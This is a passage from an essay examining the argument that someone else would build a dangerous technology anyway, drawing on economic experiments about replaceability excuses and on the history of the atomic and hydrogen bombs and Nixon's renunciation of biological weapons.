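When deciding alone, 46.0% of people took the money. In groups of eight, 58.6% did, even though a member whose choice decided the outcome would be killing eight mice rather than one. The difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Every mouse in every group died, but this was due more to the rule that one person taking the money killed all eight mice than to the excuse that someone else would do it. If people had been as willing to refuse in groups as they were alone, all eight members would still have refused in fewer than one group in a hundred.

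The reasoning that Falk and colleagues attribute to most participants is simple. Let s be the chance that refusing saves the mice, and suppose that their deaths would trouble someone as much as losing c euros. If that person cares only about outcomes, they will take the €10 when

s × c ≤ 10.

Someone who would give up €50 to save the mice therefore refuses when deciding alone, because s is then 1. In a group, the same person cares just as much about the mice but takes the money if they think there is at most a 20% chance that all seven others will refuse. Each person who reasons this way also makes it less likely that anyone else is pivotal, which gives the others more reason to take the money.

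Participants' choices largely fitted this account. The less likely they thought it was that everyone else would refuse, the more often they took the money. But about 18% of those who were certain that refusing would achieve nothing refused anyway. Some may have been following something like the Solzhenitsyn principle that Glover rejected, although Falk and colleagues allow that some may have made a mistake.

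Falk and colleagues estimate from these choices that the death of eight mice troubled the average participant as much as losing about €71. They also estimate that only 9% would have taken the money if each had decided alone whether eight mice would die. These figures depend on assumptions about how people's concern for mice varies, but they suggest that most members would have preferred everyone in their group to refuse, which no member could bring about alone.

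The participants did not know that a laboratory had bred these mice for research, found them unsuitable and would normally have gassed them all. A participant who refused still saved a mouse, because the experimenters kept their promise to let those mice live. Someone who knew what the laboratory normally did might have overlooked this and said that the mice were going to die anyway. People who use the inevitability argument can make the same mistake if they treat a forecast of what will happen by default as a forecast of what will happen whatever they do.

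### Going first and going later

Falk and colleagues then ran the experiment with a charity for children with cancer instead of mice. Participants could keep €10 or let the charity have €15. In groups of eight, the charity received €120 only if nobody kept the money, and this didn't happen in any group. Of the people deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% of those in groups, a larger and statistically clearer difference than with the mice.

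Another 240 people decided one after another, in groups of eight, knowing what earlier members had done. All participants expected to decide only once, but most then had a surprise second round. The table shows the share who kept the money.

| How people decided | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 39.7% | less than one point higher |
| In groups, all at once | 58.3% | 70.8% |
| In groups, one after another | 72.1% | 86.3% |
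| First in a group deciding one after another | 43.3% | 76.7% |

In the first round, people who went first behaved much like people who decided alone. They could not point to anyone who had already ruined the donation, and they may have hoped to set an example. Once somebody had kept the money, almost everyone after them kept it too, and they were right that refusing could no longer help the charity.

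Setting an example mostly did not work. The donation survived for only two of the 17 people who went first and refused, and in the second round most people who went first kept the money. Glover's spiral, in which each refusal makes the next one easier, needs early refusals to have some visible success. Here one person keeping the money was enough to destroy the donation, which made a spiral about as hard to start as possible. A spiral may be easier to start against a technology if each refusal delays the technology a little or makes it more expensive.

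### Whether a social norm blocks the excuse

The mouse and charity experiments don't show whether people use the excuse for any selfish act or only for acts they don't firmly regard as wrong. Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir of the University of Zurich studied whether people were more willing to take a selfish action when another participant could take it if they didn't, and whether this depended on a social norm, meaning a shared view of which behaviour is acceptable.

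*The limits to moral erosion in markets*, a working paper by Bartling and Özdemir (2017), reported that participants did not use the excuse when a norm classified the selfish action as immoral. Without such a norm, they were more inclined to act selfishly if somebody else could otherwise do so. On this account, the possibility of being replaced can sway people who have no settled view of an action, but it doesn't make them willing to do something that they and everyone around them condemn.

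In the more cautious journal version, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) conclude from a series of experiments that their data are "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm can limit the effect of the excuse. The change of wording matters because acts that people condemn usually differ in other ways from acts they tolerate, so it is hard to be sure that the norm itself makes the difference. Small effects are also easy to miss, which makes it harder to show that replaceability has no effect on condemned acts than to show that it has some effect on tolerated ones.

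A norm might block the excuse for at least two reasons. People may regard the act as absolutely prohibited, as some would regard George's weapons research. Or they may fear disapproval, and being replaceable offers little protection from that because others will still blame whoever did it. If fear of disapproval is the reason, the norm should weaken where nobody is watching, or among colleagues who all do the same thing.

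Either way, the finding matters for new technologies, because the first people to consider building one often have to decide before society has formed a view of it. Chemists already knew what other people thought of nerve gas when George was looking for work. If Bartling and Özdemir are right, the replacement excuse should be most effective before such a view forms. A norm could also weaken the excuse even if other builders might still be available, because each would have to defend the act on its own merits.

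### Norms that people hold and don't follow

The most serious evidence against relying on norms comes from *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024). In each of its experimental markets, five buyers and five sellers could profit by trading anonymously, but every unit they traded cancelled a donation of about €1.50 to UNICEF for measles vaccines.

In a separate question, 841 of 1,022 participants rated it socially inappropriate to take €1 for oneself instead of giving €1.50 to UNICEF.

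The experimenters varied how much each person could trade. In one market, each person could trade one unit, as in Falk and Szech's experiment. In another, each could trade three units, but the market was larger, so a refusal had about as much effect as in the first market. In the last, unrestricted market, any trader could serve everybody, so nobody could prevent a trade by refusing to make it. The experimenters also had other participants make similar choices alone, as many times as the traders did, to rule out the explanation that had undermined Falk and Szech's result.

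In the single-unit and three-unit markets, people behaved somewhat more selfishly than they did alone. In the unrestricted market, their trading was statistically indistinguishable from that of people who didn't care about the vaccines. The contrast is clearest for trades that brought tiny profits and did comparatively large damage, which 83% of participants tried to make in the unrestricted market, compared with 16% in the single-unit market and 32% in the three-unit one.

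The 83% includes most of the participants, which counts against the alternative explanation that a few unscrupulous people did nearly all the trading in an unrestricted market while everyone else abstained. Ziegler and colleagues also formed groups of people who had all shown roughly average concern for the vaccines when they decided alone, and told them so. These groups traded just as selfishly. In another test, the experimenters showed people selected information from earlier sessions. People who came to believe from this that more of the others were trading then traded more themselves. This is better evidence that beliefs about replacement affect behaviour than the correlation in the mouse experiment, where people stated their beliefs only after they had chosen.

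Participants considered trading about equally inappropriate after all three kinds of market. People in the unrestricted market cancelled vaccines while recognising that this was socially inappropriate, which suggests that many of them treated replaceability as an excuse rather than a justification. It doesn't prove this, since someone can know that most people disapprove of an act and still privately think it is fine when refusing would save nobody.

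The setting may explain why these results differ from those of Bartling and Özdemir. Miguel Abellan points out in *If I don't buy it, someone else will* that Bartling and Özdemir, like Falk and colleagues, studied the excuse outside a market. In a market, people bargain, compete and repeatedly watch others make the trade they were hesitating over. Another possibility is that a norm has to be strong as well as clear, and that few people feel strongly about €1.50. Neither explanation has much direct evidence yet. For now, it seems safest to conclude that a norm can limit the excuse in some settings, but that most people's disapproval is not enough when competition is intense and no one person's choice determines the outcome.

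### What people come to believe about everyone else

People who want to build a technology may find it convenient to believe that they would build it better than others would. Di Tella and colleagues (2015) studied whether people come to think badly of others when doing so benefits them, and economists now often cite their work as evidence that people distort their beliefs to excuse selfish behaviour.

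Alexander Danzer and Matthias Holzmann tested whether merely hearing an excuse can have this effect. In early 2025, they surveyed 2,408 people chosen to represent Germany's adult population. Each person made three choices between a cheaper product and one with lower carbon emissions: an ordinary or an organic cotton T-shirt, apples from New Zealand or Germany, and a flight or a train from Munich to Paris. For a random fifth of participants, one choice had real consequences. Choosing the cheaper product earned them the difference in price, up to €25, and choosing the other paid for a matching cut in emissions.

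Some participants read a replacement excuse before choosing, for instance that the flight would leave anyway and someone else might take the seat. Others read a waste excuse, that the seat might stay empty. Both groups also read neutral facts about the situation. A third group read only those facts, and a control group read nothing extra. The table shows how many people in the control group chose the cheaper product and how many percentage points each text added.

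| Cheaper product | Control group | Neutral facts | Replacement excuse | Waste excuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary T-shirt | 36.3% | +4.6 | +7.2 | +12.2 |
| New Zealand apples | 22.5% | −0.8 | +1.9 | +8.2 |
| Flight | 29.5% | +3.6 | +6.7 | +12.4 |

*Excuse My Behavior* (Danzer and Holzmann, 2025), a preliminary draft, reported that both excuses made people more selfish and led them to think selfish choices were more common. A newer analysis, *Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence* (Holzmann, 2026), found weaker evidence that the replacement excuse has these effects. The excuse raised selfish choices of T-shirts and flights above the control group's level, but not significantly above the level among people who had read only the neutral facts. It changed people's estimates of others' choices only for flights, raising the estimated share who would fly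 by 3.6 points. The waste excuse raised the estimates for all three products, by 4 to 6 points.

This is surprising, because hearing that the seat might stay empty is, if anything, a reason to think that fewer people are flying. Holzmann suggests that people who had chosen selfishly had more need to justify themselves, and so decided that others were doing the same. Participants in general were already too pessimistic, overestimating the share of people choosing the cheaper product by 11 percentage points for T-shirts, 18 for flights and 23 for apples. In a second survey, the researchers told some of them the true figures, but this made little difference to their choices.

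Falk and colleagues found the opposite error in their charity experiment. Participants greatly overestimated the chance that everyone else in their group would refuse the money. The researchers also asked 87 people with nothing at stake for the same estimate, and their average answer was about the same. If the participants had been looking for an excuse, they should have been more pessimistic about the others than these outsiders were, but they weren't. So the temptation to think badly of others doesn't always have much effect, even when money is at stake.

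People can also become too pessimistic about others without deceiving themselves. In an earlier version of their paper, Ziegler and colleagues reported that people who had traded in the multi-unit markets greatly underestimated how much the other traders cared about the vaccines. These traders had seen almost everyone trade and concluded that almost nobody minded. They didn't allow enough for the possibility that the others, like them, traded because refusing would have changed nothing.

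A developer who believes that rival companies are reckless may be making this mistake sincerely. It sees its rivals build quickly and infers that they don't care about the danger, while they infer the same about it. Such behaviour is decent evidence for the replaceability claim, since the traders were right to expect that somebody else would make the trade. It is much weaker evidence for the better-builder claim, which requires rivals to be more careless than the speaker, not just equally unwilling to stop alone. In the test of outcomes, the mistake makes Ho, the harm if others build, look larger than it is, and taking part look better as a result.

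As long as competition stops a rival from acting on its private scruples, they have little effect on what it does. But a rival that would rather stop might join an agreement to do so, unlike one that doesn't care, so a developer that misjudges its rivals may give up too early on restraining all of them together. The developer's sincerity is little evidence that it has judged them correctly. Specific facts, such as which safety tests a rival skipped, would be better evidence.

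### How far the results reach

The stakes in these experiments were tiny compared with those of building a dangerous technology, and it isn't obvious which way this biases the results. An objection that wouldn't stop people from taking €10 might stop them from risking a catastrophe, but they might also find it much harder to turn down a fortune or a career. The participants were also individuals, and in the mouse and charity experiments mainly students. A company's investors, employees or lawyers may object to a decision, but the company can also divide the work so that nobody in particular feels responsible for the result.

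Participants also knew how replacement worked. The experimenters told them that one person's choice would kill all eight mice, or that any trader could serve the whole market, so they only had to guess what the others would do. A developer also has to guess whether a rival has the skill and money to take its place, and how many months that would take. This uncertainty makes convenient beliefs easier to hold than they were in the laboratory. A real refusal may also delay the technology even if a replacement eventually arrives, whereas a mouse that one person spared and another killed gained no extra time.

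Most importantly, nobody in these experiments could make the outcome less harmful by taking part in place of someone else. A mouse dies even if the person who takes the €10 is reluctant, and UNICEF loses €1.50 whoever makes the trade. The experiments therefore test only the weak form of the inevitability argument and provide no direct evidence about people who take part to reduce the harm. Falk and colleagues suspect that claims like Johnson's are often excuses too, but they didn't test one.

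Abstaining was also the only way most participants could oppose the harm. An experiment in Holzmann's dissertation gave buyers another way. They could purchase up to two products, each of which earned them €2 and reduced a donation that would have offset carbon emissions. Some buyers had a market to themselves, while others went first in a market shared with a second buyer, who could take whatever they left. Buyers who could be replaced did not buy more on average than those who were alone, and more of them bought exactly one product, perhaps to leave one for the other person. Total purchases still rose by 0.68 products per market, because second buyers took much of what the first had left.

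The participants then voted on a carbon price that would apply to everyone in their group. Sharing a market lowered support by about five percentage points when the revenue went to the general state budget, but didn't significantly reduce it when the revenue went back to the participants or to environmental projects. Truly reluctant buyers might have been expected to welcome the rule, but Holzmann thinks some voters were worried about pricing other people out of the market. That is a respectable reason to oppose the rule, so a vote against it doesn't prove that someone's regret was insincere.

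## The atomic and hydrogen bombs

Unlike the participants in these experiments, someone who builds a weapon because a rival may build it first usually has to guess what that rival is doing in secret. Physicists in Britain and the United States guessed twice, starting in 1939 about a German atomic bomb and ten years later about a Soviet hydrogen bomb. Germany had given up any serious attempt by the time the American project became large. The Soviet Union was working on a hydrogen bomb, but it is doubtful whether the United States had to hurry to build one first.

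The argument in these cases differs slightly from the one George heard. The older chemist wanted George to take the job because he would do the research slowly. The physicists feared that an enemy would have the weapon when they didn't, so they had reason to work as fast as possible. This makes a mistake about the rival more harmful, since anyone who hurries to beat a nonexistent rival needlessly brings the weapon into existence sooner.

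### The fear of a German bomb

At the end of 1938, two chemists in Berlin discovered fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had largely drafted. In it, Einstein warned that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs and mentioned that Germany had stopped selling ore from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. He asked Roosevelt only to secure a supply of uranium and speed up research, not to build a bomb.

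Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had reached the same fear independently. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalled realising in February 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium could cause a powerful explosion. He thought scientists should not make such weapons and tried to forget the idea. He worried, in words quoted by The Independent, "that someone would put the idea into practice"; it didn't occur to him that he would do it himself. After Germany overran Poland, he began experiments in Liverpool, and in early 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb.

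Rotblat wanted the bomb only so that the Allies could threaten to retaliate if Hitler had one. This is a strong form of the inevitability argument because an Allied bomb would have made Hitler less likely to use his, but it depends entirely on Hitler having one.

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939. Germany had excellent physicists, and its army started a uranium project that year. But in 1942, the year the United States set up the Manhattan Project, the German army concluded that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war and gave up control of the work. German physicists continued on a modest scale, mostly trying to build a reactor, and hadn't achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction when the war ended.

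McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that a "false fear" of what Hitler might be trying to do had spurred Roosevelt's decision to build the bomb. That is a little unfair to Roosevelt, who made the decision in 1941, when the German army had not yet decided whether to pursue one. But it fairly describes the fear that kept many people working on the bomb in 1943 and 1944.

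The Allies eventually sent a mission of soldiers and scientists, code-named Alsos, behind their advancing armies to find out how close Germany was to a bomb. In late 1944 the mission reached Strasbourg and found evidence that the Germans had no large-scale bomb project, according to another article in The New York Review of Books. The discovery came more than five years after Einstein's letter and about eight months before the first American test.

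Rotblat had guessed the answer sooner, without any secret reports. As soon as he saw how much effort the bomb demanded of the United States, whose industry was untouched by the war, he thought it very unlikely that Germany could match it. He stayed because he couldn't be sure that the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut. Even a small chance of that might have justified carrying on when the rival was Hitler. But an argument based on that chance was very hard to refute, because no estimate of Germany's resources could rule out a shortcut and only people on the ground could show that nobody had found one.

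Even then, the news didn't reach everyone whose decision depended on it. According to his biographer Stan Norris, General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, accepted the Alsos findings at the end of November or the beginning of December 1944 and tried to limit the news to keep the scientists working. Norris wrote this in a comment on *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, a blog post by the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012). If so, some of the scientists continued to rely on a belief that Groves knew to be false, which would give them a decent excuse but not him.

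### Rotblat and the colleagues who stayed

Rotblat heard about the German programme from James Chadwick, who led the British scientists at Los Alamos, and within days he asked to leave. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. He gave his reasons in a 1985 essay, "Leaving the Bomb Project", part of which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History has published as *Rotblat Account*.

In the essay, Rotblat recalls Groves remarking over dinner at the Chadwicks' house in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then dying in their thousands fighting Germany. Rotblat felt that this betrayed an ally, but he stayed at Los Alamos for another eight months. Norris reasonably concludes that the news about Germany better explains why he left.

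Rotblat asked himself why other scientists who had joined because of Germany did not leave too. From conversations before his departure and long afterwards, he gives three reasons:

- Most often, they were curious. They wanted to know whether the theoretical predictions would come true, and thought that the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test.
- Some thought that the bomb would save many American lives by quickly ending the war with Japan. They would work to prevent any further use once there was peace.
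- Others agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared that taking a stand alone would harm their careers.

He adds that all these people were a minority, and that most scientists on the project had no moral scruples about it and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

None of these reasons depends on a rival building the bomb. The argument about Japan may be a good one, but it is an argument for using the bomb, and Rotblat had joined the project to prevent its use. It replaced the original justification without any pause in the work. Satisfying curiosity and advancing a career are private benefits of the kind that the weak form of the inevitability argument has to rely on.

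Waiting until after the test also left only three weeks for debate, since the test took place on 16 July 1945 and the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August. Some scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory started earlier. In June, a committee led by James Franck unsuccessfully urged the government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. People who stay in a project to influence how others use its results need to know when the decision will be made, and most of the scientists at Los Alamos didn't know this.

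Rotblat is recalling his colleagues' motives forty years later, and he disagreed with their choice, so his account may be a little unkind to them. His own motives were also more mixed than the usual story suggests. His biographer Andrew Brown argues that he was partly pushed out. As Wellerstein reports Brown's view, Groves was uneasy about foreign scientists taking their knowledge home after the war, and Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish nationality. French scientists working with the British in Canada had caused a diplomatic row by wanting to return to Paris, where their old boss was a known Communist, so it suited Chadwick to have only British citizens in his team. Rotblat also went on teaching nuclear physics for some years to people he knew would work on the British bomb.

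This makes Rotblat's departure weaker evidence of his sincerity, since leaving shows the most when someone could comfortably have stayed. But it doesn't affect his argument. If the only reason to build the bomb was to deter a German one, that reason had gone, regardless of who wanted him to leave New Mexico.

Nothing suggests that Rotblat's departure delayed the bomb. A colleague could have told him, truthfully, that the work would go on without him, as the older chemist told George. Glover argued in reply that someone who refuses can do something more useful and influence others by example. Rotblat did find more useful work. He turned to medical physics, organised a travelling exhibition about the good and evil uses of nuclear energy, and helped found the Pugwash Conferences, at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament.

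Rotblat could not set an example, however. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos had a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that its main claims were invented, but the chief still insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. Because nobody knew he had refused, his departure could not start the spiral of refusals that Glover describes.

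Rotblat wrote that he was not an absolute pacifist and that he couldn't guarantee he would behave differently if the same situation arose again.

### The committee of 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. This was close to what most American atomic scientists had predicted in 1945. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the US Navy had not expected a Soviet bomb until 1965, nor the Army until 1960, though the Air Force had expected one by 1952.

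Several physicists and officials wanted to respond with a far more powerful weapon. The hydrogen bomb, then called the Super, would use a fission explosion to ignite the fusion of light elements such as deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Edward Teller had promoted the idea for years. Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, now called for an effort comparable to the Manhattan Project. The commission asked its scientific advisers what they thought.

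The General Advisory Committee (1949) met under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war. It did not oppose nuclear weapons in general, and recommended more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield and studies of how to produce more fissionable material. It also strongly favoured "boosting", in which a little fusion makes a fission bomb more efficient, provided that tests already planned for 1951 went well. It thought that an imaginative and concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the Super within five years.

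Yet none of the eight members present would endorse an all-out programme. They all hoped that "by one means or another" the world could avoid these weapons. Once scientists had solved ignition, they could make the explosion as large as they liked by adding deuterium, so the weapon could destroy hundreds of square miles and would have few targets except cities.

They disagreed about what the United States should promise. The majority, including Oppenheimer and the Harvard president James Conant, wanted an unqualified commitment not to develop the Super. They expected the objection that the Russians might build it anyway, and answered that an American programme would not deter them. If the Russians ever used the weapon, they added, the United States could retaliate with comparable effect using its large stock of atomic bombs. The majority left the inevitability claim unchallenged and disputed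 only the next step, that the United States would be safer for having built the same weapon.

The majority also hoped to limit war by example, but this argument is weak. Bundy, who knew and admired Oppenheimer, notes that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave solid reasons for thinking the Soviet Union would follow the example. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, talked to both men and couldn't see why it would.

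Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed a separate opinion. They called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light" and thought it wrong on fundamental ethical principles to start developing it. They also proposed inviting other nations to join a pledge not to proceed. They thought it highly probable that existing instruments could detect a test even without inspectors, and, like the majority, they noted that the United States already had enough atomic bombs to retaliate. Fermi and Rabi thus questioned the inevitability claim, since whether the Soviet Union built the weapon might depend partly on what the United States offered.

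### Seven minutes with Truman

Three of the five commissioners opposed the Super, but President Harry Truman turned to a new committee consisting of Acheson, the defence secretary and David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, who was against the weapon. The committee met only twice before recommending that Truman go ahead. Meanwhile, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, had argued in a paper to him that an American decision not to develop the weapon "will not prevent the development of such a weapon elsewhere", and that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have it alone.

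On 31 January 1950, the committee of three met Truman for seven minutes. According to Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, who probably heard the story from Acheson, Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, everyone nodded, and he said, "In that case, we have no choice." He announced only that the commission would continue its work, but six weeks later he ordered an all-out programme (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). By then the physicist Klaus Fuchs had confessed to passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, and his confession influenced that order.

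Truman asked whether the Russians could build the weapon. He didn't ask whether they would build it if the United States proposed that neither side should, or how dangerous it would be to find out. A yes left at least those two questions open, and it is hard to see how they could have been settled in seven minutes. He also wanted to decide before a public debate began, and newspapers had started to report the story that month.

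Some opponents of the hydrogen bomb later helped to build it. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, organised a public appeal by twelve physicists for the United States to promise not to use the bomb first. He then worked on it, at first hoping to prove it impossible. Fermi also worked on it.

Oppenheimer explained the change of mood in 1954, at the hearing that led to the loss of his security clearance. When you see something that is "technically sweet", he said, you go ahead and do it, and you argue about what to do with it only after your technical success. He said this had been true of the atomic bomb, and much the same of the hydrogen bomb. He described the 1949 hydrogen bomb programme as a tortured thing that might not have made technical sense. In 1951, Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam invented a way for a small fission explosion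 to ignite a fusion explosion of any size. After that, Oppenheimer thought, nobody could argue about the technical side.

This resembles the curiosity that Rotblat had noticed at Los Alamos, and it has nothing to do with the Russians. A defender might answer that a good design supports the inevitability claim, because if Americans could find it, so could Soviet physicists. That is a reason to think the weapon more likely, but it doesn't make the weapon less objectionable. Oppenheimer had called it a possible "weapon of genocide" only two years earlier.

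Oppenheimer's testimony may understate how strongly he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. In the exchange that Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* printed, he said that the General Advisory Committee had told the Atomic Energy Commission its opposition could not be "unqualified and permanent". But the majority statement he had signed declared that nobody should ever produce a super bomb. His opposition was one of the charges against him in 1954, so he had good reason to make it sound temporary.

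### Could the United States have waited?

Herbert York, a physicist who had been the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, tried to answer this with dates. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (York, 1975), an article he later expanded into his book *The Advisors*, starts from what the two countries tested. Yields are in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT) or megatons (millions of tons).

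| Date | Country | Test | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike, the first superbomb, too cumbersome to use as a weapon | 10 megatons |
| November 1952 | United States | King, a large bomb using only fission | 500 kilotons |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | "Joe 4", partly fusion | about 400 kilotons |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | Bravo, a superbomb that an aircraft could readily carry | 15 megatons |
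| November 1955 | Soviet Union | First superbomb | a few megatons |

The Soviet bomb of 1953 alarmed people like Strauss, who later claimed that the United States would have been at the Soviet Union's mercy if it had waited for such a test before starting. York points out that this bomb was smaller than King and that its design could not produce a true superbomb's enormous yields. It would have brought the Soviet Union roughly level with what the United States could already do with fission alone.

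York then supposes that Truman had followed the committee's advice and the Soviet Union had continued as before. The United States would still have improved its fission bombs and tested boosting. The Soviet test of August 1953 would have set off a huge American programme. If that programme had taken as long as the real one, it would have produced a device like Mike in April 1956. York thinks it might have succeeded as early as September 1955, because the theory would have been further advanced and fast computers had arrived by then.

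| First superbomb | What happened | York's worst plausible case | York's most probable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| Soviet Union | November 1955 | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 |

Even in the worst case, the United States and the Soviet Union would have developed the superbomb within months of each other. York argues that a gap of a few months would have mattered little, since building a significant number of weapons usually takes years after a successful test, and the United States had the larger industry. It also had far more fission bombs, around 3,000 by 1955 compared with about 200 for the Soviet Union.

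In York's most probable case, the Soviet Union takes longer to build a superbomb because it has no American one to learn from. The Mike test showed that a much better design existed, and York thought that analysis of its fallout might have given the Soviets useful clues. If he is right, the American programme hastened the Soviet weapon, which is the harm labelled C in the test of outcomes. In the preface to his book *The Advisors*, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Advisors* (2011), York wrote more generally that American policies had made the arms race advance substantially faster than the country's own security required.

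York also saw a possible benefit in waiting. A few years' delay might have left the decision to Dwight Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev, who were both more interested in limiting arms than Truman and Stalin had been. He thought the chance that they would have stopped the superbomb was much less than even, but that so large a benefit was worth a small risk.

### What Soviet scientists were doing

York had little Soviet evidence in 1975. Much more appeared after the Cold War, and it shows that the Soviet Union was already working on a hydrogen bomb before the American committee met. German Goncharov, in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* (1996), writes that in September 1945 a Soviet physicist suggested using an atomic explosion to fuse light nuclei. A group under Yakov Zel'dovich began theoretical work in June 1946. In March 1948, Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed American design,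 and that June the government ordered studies of a hydrogen bomb and set up special groups to carry them out. By the autumn, Andrei Sakharov, a young physicist in one of these groups, had thought of the "Layer Cake", the design that became Joe 4.

The timing makes it harder to believe that the Soviet Union would have followed an American example. Sakharov, who later became a dissident and had no wish to flatter Stalin, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and his security chief, Lavrenti Beria, would have taken American restraint for a trick or for stupidity and weakness, and would have pressed on either way. He was a junior figure in 1950 and can't have known what Stalin would have done, but he knew the programme and later dealt with Beria in person. Nobody who knew the Soviet leadership as well has made a strong case for the opposite view.

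This evidence does not undermine York's main argument, because the argument does not assume Soviet restraint. In both of his hypothetical histories, the Soviet Union goes ahead with the superbomb anyway. Refuting him would require showing that the Soviet Union could have built one well before the United States, even if the United States had resumed work in 1953.

Goncharov's account makes that seem unlikely, because Soviet leaders and scientists repeatedly reacted to American progress. Stalin's government treated the papers from Fuchs as evidence that the United States might be about to make major advances, and ordered the 1948 studies in response. Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates* reports that within four days of Truman's announcement in January 1950, a Soviet committee discussed speeding up the work. On 26 February, before Truman gave his second order, the Soviet government decided to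 build a one-megaton Layer Cake. After Mike, Beria demanded that the scientists make every effort to complete the Layer Cake.

Bravo mattered most. Soviet physicists had been looking since 1952 for a two-stage bomb, in which a fission explosion compresses a separate fusion stage, but they had grown pessimistic about making one work. News of Bravo convinced them that an effective method existed and that it required two stages. In March and April 1954, they worked out that radiation from the first stage could compress the second, and they tested a bomb using this method about 20 months later. If they had needed to see an American test first, and that test had happened on York's dates, the same 20-month delay would have put the Soviet superbomb in 1957.

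The Soviet physicists might not have needed it. Sakharov had mentioned using a second plutonium charge to compress the Layer Cake in January 1949. In January 1954, six weeks before Bravo, he and Zel'dovich described a two-stage bomb in which hot gas did the compressing. They noted that more than half the energy would start out as radiation, but didn't see that they could use it. They may have needed only one more idea. York's estimate of a delay of some years is therefore a fair guess, but his worst case of no delay can't be dismissed. His conclusion doesn't depend on which is right, because he argues that the United States would have been safe even in the worst case.

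The evidence is stronger against the popular belief that only Teller's determination kept the United States ahead of a Soviet programme built on stolen secrets. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that Bethe rejected this story, and Goncharov's history largely supports him. The design from Fuchs already included compression by radiation in the device meant to start the fusion, but Soviet physicists treated that feature as a complicated backup and didn't study it. Fuchs's papers alarmed the Soviet government far more than they showed its scientists how to build the bomb.

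### The offer that nobody made

Bundy accepted York's case "technically, but not politically". He thought that if a president had renounced the hydrogen bomb and the Soviet Union had then appeared to make a breakthrough, the political damage would have been terrible. He therefore thought Truman was right, given the choice as his advisers presented it. This is a serious point about what Truman could have survived in office, but a weaker justification for building the bomb, because it concerns how voters and Congress would have reacted to a danger that York had shown to be mostly imaginary.

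Bundy objects that the choice was too narrow. Starting from the opinion of Fermi and Rabi, he sketches an agreement under which neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would test a large thermonuclear device. It would not have required inspectors on Soviet soil, because instruments outside the country had just detected the first Soviet atomic test. Nobody could be sure of having the weapon without testing it, so a test ban would have been close to a ban on the bomb. Both sides could have continued theoretical research, so the United States would not have started from nothing if it discovered a Soviet violation.

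Such an offer would also have tested the claim on which Truman acted. In 1944, the Allies could find out whether Germany was building a bomb by sending Alsos into a captured city. Nobody could do that in Moscow, but by 1950 it was safe to assume that a Soviet programme existed. The uncertain part was whether it would continue whatever the United States did. No spy could have settled that, because the answer might have depended on an offer that Stalin had never received. In the German case, the Allies did check and learned that Germany was not building a bomb, but they continued the Manhattan Project anyway.

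Nobody seems to have studied the Fermi–Rabi proposal seriously. Bundy found no record that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to explain it further, and they didn't campaign for it. Rabi later regretted that the committee had left the lobbying to the other side. Oppenheimer understood the idea but warned a colleague that any arms-control plan less strict than existing American policy would cause too much dissent to be ready in time. In early 1952, Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American military research during the war, privately urged Acheson to seek a ban before the first true test, Mike, which took place that November. Acheson thought the programme had too much momentum to stop, and nobody took the request to Truman.

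Bundy doesn't claim that Stalin would have accepted a ban. If Sakharov's view of Stalin is right, he probably would have rejected one or tried to cheat. But if York's dates are even roughly right, a refusal would have done the United States very little harm, and it would have given Truman some evidence for saying that he had no choice.

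## Biological weapons, face search and mirror bacteria

Truman would not give up the hydrogen bomb while the Soviet Union might build one. In three later cases, people who had built or were working towards a technology gave it up without waiting for their rivals to do the same. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union then secretly enlarged its own programme. Google withheld a face-search tool in 2011, and a start-up called Clearview AI built one some years later. By 2024 several biologists had stopped trying to make mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror-image molecules. These bacteria don't exist yet, and nobody seems to be trying to make them.

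### Why the United States gave up biological weapons

By 1969 the American biological weapons programme was more than 25 years old and had produced usable weapons. That November, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up every method of biological warfare, dispose of its stocks and limit its research to defensive measures such as vaccines. He asked for nothing from the Soviet Union in return. The U.S. State Department's published history describes the decision as unilateral, and as a way to help get the Senate to ratify the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlaws the use of chemical and biological weapons in war.

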